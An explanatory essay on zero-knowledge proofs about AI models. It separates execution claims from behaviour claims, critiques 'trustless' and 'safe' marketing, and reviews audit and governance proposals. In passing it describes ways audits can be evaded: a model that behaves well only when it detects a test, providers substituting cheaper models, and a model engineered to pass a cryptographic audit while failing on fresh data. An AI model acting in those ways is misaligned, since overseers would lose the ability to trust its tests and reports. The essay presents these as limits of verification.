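# Judging claims that cryptographic proofs make AI safe, trustless or auditable

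## What a cryptographic proof about an AI model is

A cryptographic proof about an AI model is a piece of data that one party can use to convince another that a mathematical statement about the model's computation is true. The checker does not have to repeat the computation and, in many designs, never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers call the field zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) groups the field's work by the task that the proof covers: training (these weights came from running this procedure on this dataset), testing (this model got this score on this test set) and inference (this model gave this output on this input). Inference is the task that customers of hosted models pay for, and it is the simplest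 example of what a proof establishes.

### What the customer cannot see

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model "receives text and nothing else", according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving such models' outputs. The provider may have sold access to a large model and answered with a smaller one. It may have stored the weights at lower precision than advertised, skipped layers, dropped the early part of a long conversation, cut the reasoning budget, or returned a stored answer to a similar question. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists these shortcuts and notes that each one saves the provider money, and that customers can't detect them from the visible text when the provider takes them only occasionally. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions routing services that swap in a cheaper model and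 attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

### The procedure

The remedy has two stages. The provider first fixes its model in public, then proves each answer against what it fixed. Anthropic describes this sequence in presenting FlashProve, its own proof system, and Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set it out in a convenient notation:

1. The provider, who acts as the prover, publishes the architecture A (the arrangement and sizes of the model's layers) and a commitment Com(W) to the weights W. The commitment is a short string that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them.
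2. The user sends an input x.
3. The provider returns an output y and a proof π.
4. The user, or an auditor, acts as the verifier and runs a public program, Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π), which returns "accept" or "reject".

Generating a proof takes much longer than computing the output, so a provider can send the output y immediately and produce the proof π later, for the calls an auditor selects.

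Cryptographers call the public part, (A, x, y, Com(W)), the statement. The secret part is the witness: the weights W, together with any random number ρ that the provider mixed in when it made the commitment. If the verifier accepts, the prover knows a W and a ρ such that

Com(W) = Commit(W; ρ) and A(W, x) = y.

The proof shows only that the prover knows weights that open the published commitment and make the published architecture produce output y on input x.

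Suppose a toy model has two weights and computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the provider commits to the weights 3 and 5. On the input (2, 4), the output is 26. The verifier sees the input, the output and the commitment, and learns from an accepted proof that the provider knows two numbers inside the commitment for which 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 26. The weights 1 and 6 also satisfy that equation, so without the commitment the provider could use different weights for every customer. Customers who check against the same commitment all get the same model. The proof does not show whether 26 is a good answer.

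A proof also does not establish that the committed weights are those of the advertised model. Com(W) ties the provider to whatever weights it committed to, so someone still has to check which model they belong to. When the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment. Solberg has a registry publish the commitment alongside the model's release and rules out taking it from the server under suspicion. Gong and colleagues point out that an accepted proof does not show how much computation the provider spent on the answer.

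For a real language model, the statement needs more parts to close loopholes that even strong cryptography can't close. Language models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a provider that picked the random numbers could steer the choice, so Solberg derives them from a number the client supplies. The statement also includes a stopping rule, because otherwise any beginning of a valid answer would count as valid and the server could cut replies short. Finally, x has to be the full input. If the provider silently puts its own instructions before the user's prompt, a proof about the combined text proves a different statement from one about the prompt alone.

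### Binding, hiding, completeness, soundness, zero knowledge

The guarantee depends on two properties of the commitment and three of the proof. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a model it wants to keep secret. Suppose an auditor has approved the model, the company has published a commitment to it, and customers now send in their claims.

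Binding means nobody can feasibly open one commitment to two different sets of weights, so the company cannot get approval for a generous model and then refuse claims with a harsher one under the same commitment. Hiding means the commitment leaks nothing about the weights, so copying it from the company's website does not help a rival insurer reconstruct the model.

Completeness means that if the company ran the approved model on a customer's claim and both sides follow the protocol, the check accepts. Soundness means that even a dishonest company has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted, such as a statement that the approved model refused a claim that the model would actually pay.

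In this setting, soundness has to take a stronger form called knowledge soundness, which requires the prover to possess a suitable witness. Proving only that a witness exists would often mean little. A commitment of a few dozen bytes is far shorter than the weights of a large model, so a vast number of possible weight sets share it, and some of them may well give whatever output the company wants. Binding makes such weights infeasible to find but does not rule out their existence.

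Zero knowledge, the last of the five, means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The customer learns from the proof that the approved model refused the claim, but not how the model weighs age or medical history. The refusal itself is still information, and zero knowledge does not prevent someone who collects enough decisions from inferring a good deal about the model.

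Sable's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge. Each one exposes a small random portion of an encoded version of the weights, and Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a client could recover every weight by linear algebra. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public. The letters "zk" in a product claim are not evidence of secrecy either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls them largely a misnomer in "zkRollup", a blockchain technique that compresses the checking of many transactions into one short proof. The transactions are public, and the technique relies only on the proof being short. A true zkSNARK is both short and zero-knowledge, and the verifier can check it without exchanging messages with the prover.

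### From a model to equations

Proof systems of this kind work on equations between elements of a finite field. In the simplest case, these elements are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. Engineers therefore rewrite the model as an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications with a constraint for each. Peng and colleagues write the goal as C(x, w) = 0, where x now stands for everything public and w for everything secret. The toy model becomes three constraints: a = 2w₁, b = 4w₂ and a + b = 26. A real model needs many more. Solberg counts about 600 billion values that the prover must commit to when a model with 32 billion weights processes a single sequence of 16,384 tokens.

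Once the computation is expressed as constraints, the verifier can run a short random test instead of repeating the long computation. The prover encodes its values as polynomials, built so that a certain combination of them is zero everywhere exactly when all the constraints hold. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable is zero at no more than d points, so the verifier picks a point at random and checks whether the combination is zero there. In a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, the size that Sable uses for most of these tests, a nonzero polynomial of degree one million would pass with a probability below one in 10³¹. Actual protocols use polynomials in many variables and run many rounds of such tests, but the principle is the same.

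The prover avoids the conversation by computing the "random" points itself, applying a hash function to its own earlier messages. This step, the Fiat–Shamir transform, lets anyone check the proof later. It also lets a cheating prover try repeatedly in private, and the bound on its probability of success grows in proportion to the number of tries. Solberg puts Sable's error at 2⁻¹⁰³ per try, so a cheating prover that made 2⁶⁰ tries (over a billion billion) would succeed with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴³, or one in nine trillion. Soundness allows a chance of error this small, which the definition calls "negligible".

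Most of a neural network is multiplication and addition, which translate easily. Curved functions, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, don't, so designers usually replace them with public lookup tables. Rounding is the harder problem. Models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. With three digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two fours first gives 1,010. The order of additions on a graphics processor can change with the software and with how many requests it handles together. If the rounding changes one token, everything after it changes too, as Solberg points out. A(W, x) therefore has no single value to prove until someone specifies how every step is rounded.

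The usual solution is an integer version of the model in which every rounding follows a stated rule. Even then, values can wrap around because the proof uses arithmetic in a finite field. Modulo 7, the product of 3 and 5 is 1, so a careless set of constraints would let a prover claim 1 as the result instead of 15. Sable's prime is close to 2³¹, and much of its design consists of bounds that keep intermediate values from wrapping around. A forgotten bound is one of the faults that can make proof software accept a false statement.

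The integer version is also a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with public weights, agreed with the 16-bit original on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard test text. A proof about the integer version does not cover the original, so a provider that wants to prove its answers has to serve the integer version. Song regards this as the main weakness of such proofs, because a provider that honestly serves the ordinary floating-point model will sometimes give an answer it cannot prove. FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the floating-point computation against a rounding tolerance. The resulting statement is looser, and at the default settings a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass.

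### Other ways to check a computation

Exact proofs take a lot of computation. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-weight model, and in the cases Solberg measured, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Other methods take less computation, but each requires the verifier to trust or hold something more.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can sign a report of which code it runs. Allen and colleagues cite a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights. Anyone relying on the report must trust the chip's maker and whoever keeps attackers physically away from the machine.

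Rerunning the computation requires the weights, the full context and the random seed, which the customer of a closed model does not have. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes the check efficient when the verifier has the model. The provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activations for every 32 new tokens, and the verifier compares each fingerprint with its own run of the model.

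Challenge-based schemes, which their designers call "optimistic", accept a result unless somebody disputes it, and settle disputes by rerunning the computation. They work only if at least one honest party has the model's weights and monitors the results.

### Execution claims and behaviour claims

All these methods, including proofs, support an execution claim, which is a claim that a particular computation took place, so that A(W, x) = y for this x and this y. Buyers and regulators more often care about a behaviour claim, which is about how the model acts over many inputs, most of them untried. For example, "the model is accurate" means something like "A(W, x) is correct at least 95 per cent of the time for inputs x drawn from the population the model will be used on". Claims that a model is "fair" or "safe" have the same form, but people agree less on what counts as correct.

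Allen and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot about a medical oddity and gets back an urgent warning of a fatal illness and a demand for a cryptocurrency deposit. The user wants to know whether someone has tampered with the system. A valid proof of inference would rule out tampering in the sense that it would show the reply came from the committed model on the user's own prompt. The user still wouldn't know why the model wrote an extortion message.

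A proof can cover many inputs at once. The prover runs the committed model on every item of a test set, counts the correct answers and proves the total. Peng and colleagues call this "verifiable testing". It is still an execution claim, but about a longer computation. How well the score predicts accuracy on new inputs depends on where the test set came from. Luck and colleagues showed that the score can be badly misleading when the provider sees the auditor's data before committing to a model. By engineering the training data, they produced a model that could pass a cryptographic audit with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit set but got less than 30 per cent right on fresh samples from the same distribution, even though the cryptography worked as specified. Under their proposed fix, the auditor must test on data that is independent of both the model and its training data, so that ordinary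 statistics can be used to estimate accuracy on the population within a stated error.

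## What startups, blockchain projects and the press claim

The word "trustless" came to AI from cryptocurrency. In 2008 Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, proposed a payment system "based on cryptographic proof instead of trust", in which a network of computers does the checking that a bank would otherwise do. Writers later called blockchains, the shared ledgers that such networks keep, "trustless" or "trust-free". *Trust in blockchain-based systems* (Becker and Bodó, 2021) found scholars divided over the word. Some accept that blockchains let people coordinate without trusting one another. Others argue that the trust has only moved to software developers, the people who run the network, and new intermediaries such as currency exchanges.

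In a 2020 essay that also appeared on HackerNoon as *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called an application trustless if it keeps working as expected whatever any particular participant does. He wrote that blockchain applications are "never fully trustless", though some come much closer than others.

### The word enters machine learning

The phrase "trustless inference" goes back to *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, October 2022). The paper presented the first zkSNARK for an image classifier that works on full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. The classifier, a version of the small network MobileNet v2, had the right label among its top five guesses 79 per cent of the time. Checking a proof took ten seconds on ordinary hardware. The idea of proving a model's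 predictions is older. Polyhedra, a company that develops proof software, dates it to a 2020 paper on decision trees that its chief scientist co-wrote.

Kang and colleagues gave "trustless" a fairly exact meaning. Anyone can check a zkSNARK afterwards, so outsiders can "trustlessly adjudicate disputes" between a model provider and a customer, that is, without having to believe either side's account of what the server did.

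The protocols in the paper "combine ZK-SNARK proofs and economic incentives", and a later version of *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* lists their assumptions. For the result of a completed protocol to be valid, two standard mathematical problems must be hard to solve. For anyone to want to take part, an automatic escrow service must also hold the payments, and the parties must act in their own economic interest. The researchers were just as careful about what a protocol could establish about a model. Their example is a statistical claim, an accuracy of 80 per cent "with 95% probability".

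Sun (2022) presented the work that same month at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, as *Scaling up Trustless Neural Network Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. In April 2024 the same four researchers and a new lead author extended the word "trustless" from single outputs to whole audits. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) considers a rightsholder who wants to know whether a company trained its model on copyrighted works. Normally the two sides would have to agree on an auditor and give that person access to the model and the data. The researchers' method lets the company keep its weights and data secret, but not its architecture.

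### The startups of 2023

Weiss (2023) profiled the startup Modulus Labs in the Fortune article *These researchers are terrified of A.I.* By the spring of 2023, its three founders, friends in their twenties, had raised $1.3 million to pursue the idea and were looking for about $5 million more. One of them, Daniel Shorr, had written in a note the year before that cryptography was "the only mechanism for keeping these powerful algorithms accountable".

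Modulus Labs's actual project was narrower. In the video game AI Arena, players train AI fighters that compete for cryptocurrency, and the company was developing proofs that the fighter in a bout was the one its owner had trained. A commitment and a proof together can support this claim about model identity.

In the article, Jason Morton, a mathematician on leave from Penn State to build a startup, made an execution claim. He told Weiss that the technique proves "the model that they think is running is the one that's running". Daniel Kang, lead author on the 2022 paper, went further and came close to a behaviour claim. Twitter had published the code of its recommendation algorithm but kept the weights secret. Kang said that with a zero-knowledge proof, auditors could "tell with certainty that Twitter, for example, did the right thing".

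Auditors could tell that Twitter ranked the posts with the weights it had committed to, but they would still have to work out whether those weights promote the right posts. They would also need Twitter's cooperation, because nobody can make such a proof without the weights. Kang told Weiss that proofs were no panacea and that accountability would take several approaches. Ali Yahya of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the firm wanted to invest in the field, but he limited his interest to its uses in crypto.

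### Claims about execution and model identity

Many of the later texts describe a proof of inference accurately. CoinGecko's *zkML (Zero-Knowledge Machine Learning)* (2024), a glossary entry on a site that tracks cryptocurrency prices, calls it a "cryptographic certificate". Ledger's *Zero-Knowledge Machine Learning*, a glossary entry from a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, calls it a "receipt". Both entries list the model's parameters among the certificate's contents, which is misleading because a provider that keeps its weights secret reveals only a commitment to them.

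The makers of proof software can be more exact. EZKL, which publishes a toolkit, gives the example of a prover stating "I ran my private neural network on some public data" and specifying the output. Inference Labs defines a proof of correct execution as essentially a proof that all the constraints in a system of equations hold. *Mina’s zkML Library Developer Guide*, from Mina Protocol, offers developers evidence of which model ran and evidence that nobody tampered with the output, although it also calls the blockchain that checks the proof a "trustless environment". In *Checks and balances*, Andreessen Horowitz's crypto investment arm, a16z crypto, presents proofs as protection against sellers who substitute a cheaper model.

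A claim can be limited to whether a program ran correctly and still overstate how much trust a proof removes. *Giza x S-two* (Doukhan, 2025) describes the plans of Giza, a company that builds automated agents for trading cryptocurrency. Doukhan, who leads Giza's zkML work, promises a system in which integrity is "not just promised but mathematically proven" and agents that manage money "with zero trust". Elsewhere he calls the system "trust-minimized", a weaker and more defensible term. The agents were also still only planned in June 2025. The software then covered only basic operations, and the program that would let a blockchain check its proofs was planned for the last of three development phases.

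### A proposed Ethereum standard

ERC-7992, an Ethereum proposal, would give smart contracts a common way to check proofs of inference. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and can move money automatically. They can't run a large model, so they depend on "oracles", services that supply outside information. The proposal promises oracles that are "trustless", a method "guaranteeing correctness" and settlement that is "dispute-free".

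Its technical definition of correctness is narrower: "a specific model, with specific inputs, produced a specific output". The procedure has three steps:

1. The model's owner registers hashes of the weights and architecture, of the circuit, and of the key that the verifier uses to check proofs. The registry returns an identification number for the model.
2. A prover submits that number, a commitment to the input, the output and the proof.
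3. The verifier looks up the registered hashes and checks the proof against them. If anything fails to match, the whole transaction fails.

An identification number can come to refer to a different model, because the owner may replace the registered hashes and the proposal allows each implementation to keep the old number when the model changes. A lending contract that stores only the number could therefore start accepting decisions from a different model, each with a valid proof. Developers should store the hashes as well, according to the proposal's security notes.

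The same caution applies to the sample code, whose verifier calls a placeholder function that returns "true" for every proof, including an empty one. A comment marks the passage as an example, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a verifier that accepts invalid proofs.

Even with a working verifier, "dispute-free" applies only to the computation. Suppose a contract pays farmers when a model infers a drought from rainfall data. A proof can settle whether the model inferred a drought from the submitted figures, but the farmers and the insurer can still disagree about how much rain fell.

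### From execution to behaviour

Other texts move from a claim about execution to a promise about behaviour. Lagrange, which sells proofs of inference, does this in its documentation, *DeepProve*, and in a company post, Lagrange (2025). Polyhedra does it on its product page, *zkML*, and EZKL does it in its documentation. Chainlink, which provides oracles, does it in *Verifiable AI vs Trusted AI*, an explainer with a disclaimer that a language model wrote it or substantially helped write it.

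| Text | Execution claim | Behaviour claim in the same text | What the second claim promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange, documentation | "The results are accurately computed according to that model" | "Prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior" | Safety |
| Lagrange, post of May 2025 | "the output Y came from running the model on input X" | "credit decisions from banks are proven to be made fairly" | Fairness |
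| Polyhedra, product page | "verify that an AI model was executed correctly" | "not only accurate—but also provable and trustworthy" | Quality |
| Chainlink, explainer | "a specific model was executed correctly on a given dataset" | "outputs are accurate and entirely free from tampering" | Quality |
| EZKL, documentation | "confirm the use of designated mathematical steps" | "can prove that they are acting in good faith" | Accountability |

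**Quality.** Claims that a proof shows an output is good usually rely on the words "correct" and "accurate". An output can be correct because the model really computed it or because it is true. In an announcement by Talus, a business partner, Lagrange combines the two in its description of itself: developers can prove that models "ran correctly and produced accurate results". If a model misreads a scan and misses a tumour, the hospital can still obtain a valid proof that the model computed the wrong diagnosis.

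In TechRadar's *Why AI needs zkML*, Polyhedra's chief technology officer asks how people can know whether information from an AI system "is accurate". He replies that zkML ensures outputs are "produced as expected", which answers a different question. In a CoinMarketCap glossary entry, *ZKML (Zero-Knowledge Machine Learning)*, Rob Viglione similarly moves from the worry that someone has tampered with a model or falsely advertised it to the need for accuracy and reliability in finance and healthcare, and then presents zero-knowledge proofs as the remedy. He also expects verified models to carry a badge like a website's security certificate. That comparison is more apt, because a certificate helps a browser establish which site it has reached, and a dishonest shop can have one too.

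**Fairness.** Polyhedra also offers to prove that AI systems "don't use sensitive attributes (like race or gender)" in their decisions. If the published architecture has no input for race, a proof can show that a decision came from a model without that input. But the model may still treat groups differently, because postcodes, names and shopping habits can carry information about race.

The fair credit decisions Lagrange describes would require proving more than that "the output Y came from running the model on input X". A bank could prove that its committed model approved two groups of test applicants at rates within two percentage points of each other. Somebody would first have to decide that equal approval rates are the right measure of fairness, and that the test applicants resemble the real ones.

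**Safety.** Lagrange makes the largest claims here. In its documentation, it warns of AI systems that behave one way in safety tests and another in deployment. Proofs of inference would expose a company that tested one model and deployed another, but not a single model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because the same weights run both times and every proof is valid. Lagrange also promises in the documentation that people will be able to "understand and verify AI logic", although the product's selling point is that the weights stay hidden.

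Elsewhere in its documentation, Lagrange calls the software "humanity's safeguard against deceptive or misaligned AI systems". The notes to a podcast about the company, Epicenter's *Lagrange*, suggest that alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, "could be solved through cryptographic verification". According to a company announcement in Shapefin's *Lagrange Labs Achieves First Cryptographic Proof of Google’s Gemma3 LLM Inference*, defence contractors could confirm that critical AI "operates within defined parameters". This could be an execution claim if the parameters are output limits that a circuit can check, such as a maximum speed, but it becomes a behaviour claim if they are a mission's rules of conduct.

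Another announcement for the same market, EnvZone's *Lagrange Labs brings cryptographic AI verification to Oracle Cloud*, offers "cryptographic guarantees beyond statistical confidence". But the buyer still needs field tests to answer statistical questions, such as how often a target-recognition model will mistake a bus for a tank.

**Accountability.** EZKL gives three examples before its claim about good faith. In one, a medical researcher tests a disease-detection model on private patient records and proves the score to a reviewer who can't see them. The reviewer learns that the committed model got this score on the committed records. Good faith would also require that the records are genuine and that the researcher didn't leave out the difficult cases. In another, a hedge fund proves how well its secret model performs. This evidence is better because an investor supplies the test data,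 but the investor still learns how the model performs on that data and nothing about the fund managers' motives.

### Who gains from the larger claims

Several of these writers have a documented commercial interest. Lagrange's customers pay for proofs in proportion to the computing work, and its network uses its own cryptocurrency token, LA, to pay the operators who generate them. Lagrange first announced that it had raised $17.2 million from investors and later put the total at $21.5 million. TechRadar discloses that a Polyhedra executive contributed its article as an opinion piece. CoinMarketCap's entry ends with a biography of Viglione, who runs the studio behind zkVerify, another zero-knowledge project. These interests give the writers a reason to describe a large market, but they are not evidence that anyone set out to mislead.

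Companies with something to sell don't always overclaim. Chainscore Labs' *Why zkML Makes AI Models Accountable* presents accountability as an investment thesis and ends with an offer of a free quote. It makes the common promise that fairness audits can show a credit model "didn't use prohibited features". But a later section, "The Bear Case", concedes that proofs "verify computation, not truth", that they do not explain a decision, and that they can hide biases learned from the training data behind a valid check. A buyer who reads only the first half would miss these limits.

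### Industry writers who state the limits

Some people in the industry draw the line clearly. The anonymous publication AI x Crypto Systems, in *zkML Inference Proof*, advises developers to read a proof as "a receipt for execution, not as a certificate of intelligence". Its list of warning signs includes the phrases "zkML proves the answer is correct" and "zkML removes the need for audits". It also suggests a practical test. Take a proof that passes, change the claimed output by one value and run the verifier again. If the check still passes, the proof isn't tied to that output. (The placeholder in ERC-7992 would fail this test at once.)

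In BlockEden.xyz's *ZK-ML Lets You Prove an AI Model Ran Correctly* (2026), a discussion on a blockchain company's forum, one contributor imagines a proof for a deliberately poisoned model: "The proof is mathematically flawless. The model is malicious." The contributor thinks the real security work is establishing who approved the committed model, when somebody last audited it and how it may change. Claims about what proofs can't do can also go out of date. The thread's opening post says that proofs can't handle language models with billions of weights, but Solberg's system proves the outputs of one with 32 billion.

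Noda, who writes for the same company, complained in 2026 that decentralised AI projects had spent years proving that computations took place without answering a corporate buyer's question, "is the model any good?" In another post, Noda credited the same kind of proof with "creating perfect audit trails for compliance". A proof can make a record of computations hard to falsify, but a complete audit trail also requires a way to ensure that the provider proved every decision and kept the proofs.

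These examples can illustrate how the claims shift, but not how common overclaiming is. Measuring that would take a representative sample of the industry's texts, because striking sentences are easier to find than careful ones.

### What US law requires of advertisers

Federal law in the United States prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under a 1984 policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still applies, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for every objective claim, stated or implied, when they make it. If an advertisement mentions a level of support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that much. The same rule would seem to apply to "mathematically proven". It probably would not apply to Polyhedra's motto "In maths we trust", which makes no testable claim.

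The FTC has applied this rule to AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without the evidence to support that claim. The company agreed to an order that forbids it to misrepresent the software's accuracy or its performance across groups. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate. According to the complaint, independent tests on general-purpose text had found it 53 per cent accurate. The resulting order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for claims about the tool's effectiveness when it makes them.

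Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the accusations, and neither case concerned a claim that cryptography had verified a model. The IntelliVision case is still relevant to the claim that credit decisions are "proven to be made fairly", because the FTC asked for evidence of how the software performed for different groups of people. A lender with only valid proofs of inference would have evidence of which model made its decisions, but would still need evidence that they were fair.

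## What policy and governance writing claims

Governance researchers were looking for ways to check AI developers' promises before startups began selling proofs of inference. In April 2020, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Many developers had announced ethical principles by then, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone was following them. The paper called for "verifiable claims", meaning statements specific enough for evidence to count against them. Its ten recommendations included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, secure hardware and tools for computing on private data, but none was devoted to proofs of inference.

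Later authors give such proofs a larger role. Readers need to know whether anyone can make the proof today or the authors expect it only after years of research, and whether it would be enough to show that a developer had obeyed a rule. The answers are usually in the technical sections, but several titles and summaries are less precise.

### Proofs of inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of governing AI models once they are in use, on a four-level scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Zero-knowledge proofs of inference are at the third level, "requires R&D", which means that key components are missing and readiness is roughly five to ten years away. Ansari also reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026, and found that none of them offered such proofs. Ansari sees the cost of generating them for the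 largest models as the obstacle.

The estimate of five to ten years now looks too long. In November Anthropic released the code of FlashProve, which has an overhead of 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg's system already has a lower overhead, though it does not hide the weights. The finding about the vendors' products still stands, because FlashProve is a prototype and customers cannot order it as a service.

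Ansari's ratings are also easy to misquote. Ansari rates zkML "inadequate" against a dishonest provider, whether that provider has few resources or those of a state, because no vendor sells the technique yet. Without that reason, the rating looks damning, since the purpose of a proof of inference is to catch a dishonest provider. Ansari rates zkML "irrelevant" to domestic regulation for the same reason, and notes that such ratings could change once a product exists.

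The paper's count of commercially available methods needs similar care. According to the abstract, fifteen of the twenty methods already have commercial technology behind them, with a general caveat that the level of assurance varies. One of the fifteen is the reporting of test results. In the technical section, Ansari explains that only the plain version is deployable, where a developer or its customer runs a test and records the score. The version that outsiders could check cryptographically still "requires R&D", and no vendor has it. Yet in discussing treaties, Ansari calls the method "capability-evaluation attestation" and gives it the top rating because treaty partners need claims that third parties can verify, which only the unbuilt cryptographic version offers.

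In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together over 100 researchers and engineers for a workshop where the mood was more hopeful. FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proving which version of a model is running as "technically tractable with current methods", which include secure hardware and rerunning the computation as well as cryptographic proofs. Its forecast for proofs alone is more cautious, with real-time proofs for the most capable models increasingly plausible "in coming years". The recap also says that many of the approaches are not ready for use at scale.

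FAR.AI's event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), refers to techniques that could enable third parties to "verify the safety and security of AI systems". A proof of inference shows that a model was run as specified, so citing that sentence in support of such proofs would turn a claim about execution into a claim about behaviour.

Anthropic claims less for its own work, suggesting that proofs of inference "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", which are rules that slow the development of stronger models. Such rules would mainly restrict training, whereas a proof of inference concerns the answers of a finished model. Proofs of inference might still help account for how chips were used, since chips used all month to answer customers can't have been used for training. But they would not be enough on their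 own, because, as Gong and colleagues pointed out, an accepted proof does not show how much computation the provider spent on an answer.

### Proofs of training

Many existing rules depend on facts about training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on developers to report the figure. A proof of training would show that a set of weights was produced by a stated procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) presents such proofs as a way for developers to give regulators assurances, including under the EU AI Act, and describes them as feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models".

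In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to reach the largest models. Instead of proving a whole training run, the developer would prove randomly chosen pieces of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that fix the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every training step, the developer publishes hashes of selected intermediate results. A device that the auditor has installed separately records hashes of the data passing between machines.
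3. The auditor picks a step. The developer reruns it from stored weights and proves, without revealing them, that the published procedure gives both the intermediate results and the recorded traffic.

Without the auditor's device, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place. The proposal therefore relies on physical access to the data centre as well as on cryptography. A weaker variant uses network hardware that signs its own records, so the auditor has to trust that hardware.

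The strength of the claim varies within the paper. The title calls verification "possible". In the abstract, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect "a deployable proof of concept" in about 36 months. The list of contributions omits "proof of concept" and describes the architecture itself as "deployable within approximately 36 months". A table comparing the design with earlier systems lists targets for the design that, as a note acknowledges, nobody has measured yet. The paper also lists thirteen open problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), reinforcement learning after the main training run, or training spread over several data centres. The authors acknowledge that the first two are increasingly important for the most capable models.

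One proposal for cryptographic proofs about AI training promises to add only a "single-digit" percentage to the cost of training, but its own estimate for a model with 405 billion weights is about 2 to 10 per cent. Most of that comes from making the computation exactly repeatable, a figure taken from tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors. In another common set-up, where several chips share the work of one layer, existing methods for making the computation repeatable reduce communication speed between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The estimate also leaves out generating the proofs, which is counted separately, so comparing it with an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times overhead makes the proposal look better than it should. The proposal has a detailed design and gives good reasons to think that the earlier figure can be improved on. That is a fair basis for funding research,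 but a regulator could not write a rule around it yet.

Even a working "proof of training" may not establish what a regulator wants to know. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for language models, the public part of the statement consists of the architecture, the training objective, some evaluation text, a commitment to the weights and a claimed number. A trainer can't swap in other weights or claim a number that the committed weights don't reach on that text. But the public part includes neither the training data nor the amount of computation, so the proof could not show that a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations.

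### From a proof to a finding of compliance

A valid proof may not show compliance. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a company produce zero-knowledge proofs for its auditors. According to the abstract, the proofs concern well-defined computations, and auditors can use them "as input to a regulatory compliance determination", so the auditor still decides whether the company complies. The title is less exact, since it suggests that the proofs themselves demonstrate compliance.

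The current capabilities that Scaramuzza and colleagues demonstrate are also modest. They tested their software on models for tabular data and on versions of MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and they recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand. For a continuous stream of answers, methods that need less computation check only a sample.

One example policy writing gives of the problem auditors face is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Proofs that the software had been executed correctly would all have been valid, as they would be for an AI model that behaves well only under test. Catching the deception required measuring the cars' exhaust in ordinary traffic.

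Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a related point about the rules themselves in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that Brundage co-wrote. Even if inspectors established beyond doubt that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, somebody would still have to work out whether a score below that limit means the risk is acceptable. They say this in the summary, where they also warn that many of the technologies they discuss do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

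*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon". Quoted alone, this would suggest that the technology is ready, but a few lines later the paper says that "the vast majority" of the approaches it covers need years of research first. The two statements are consistent because inspectors can replace much of the missing technology. They can visit data centres, count chips and install cameras straight away, provided the governments concerned let them in.

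According to the same paper, even if solving the technical problems let inspectors be sure that they were testing the right model and that nobody was leaking its secrets, the science of evaluation might still be too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

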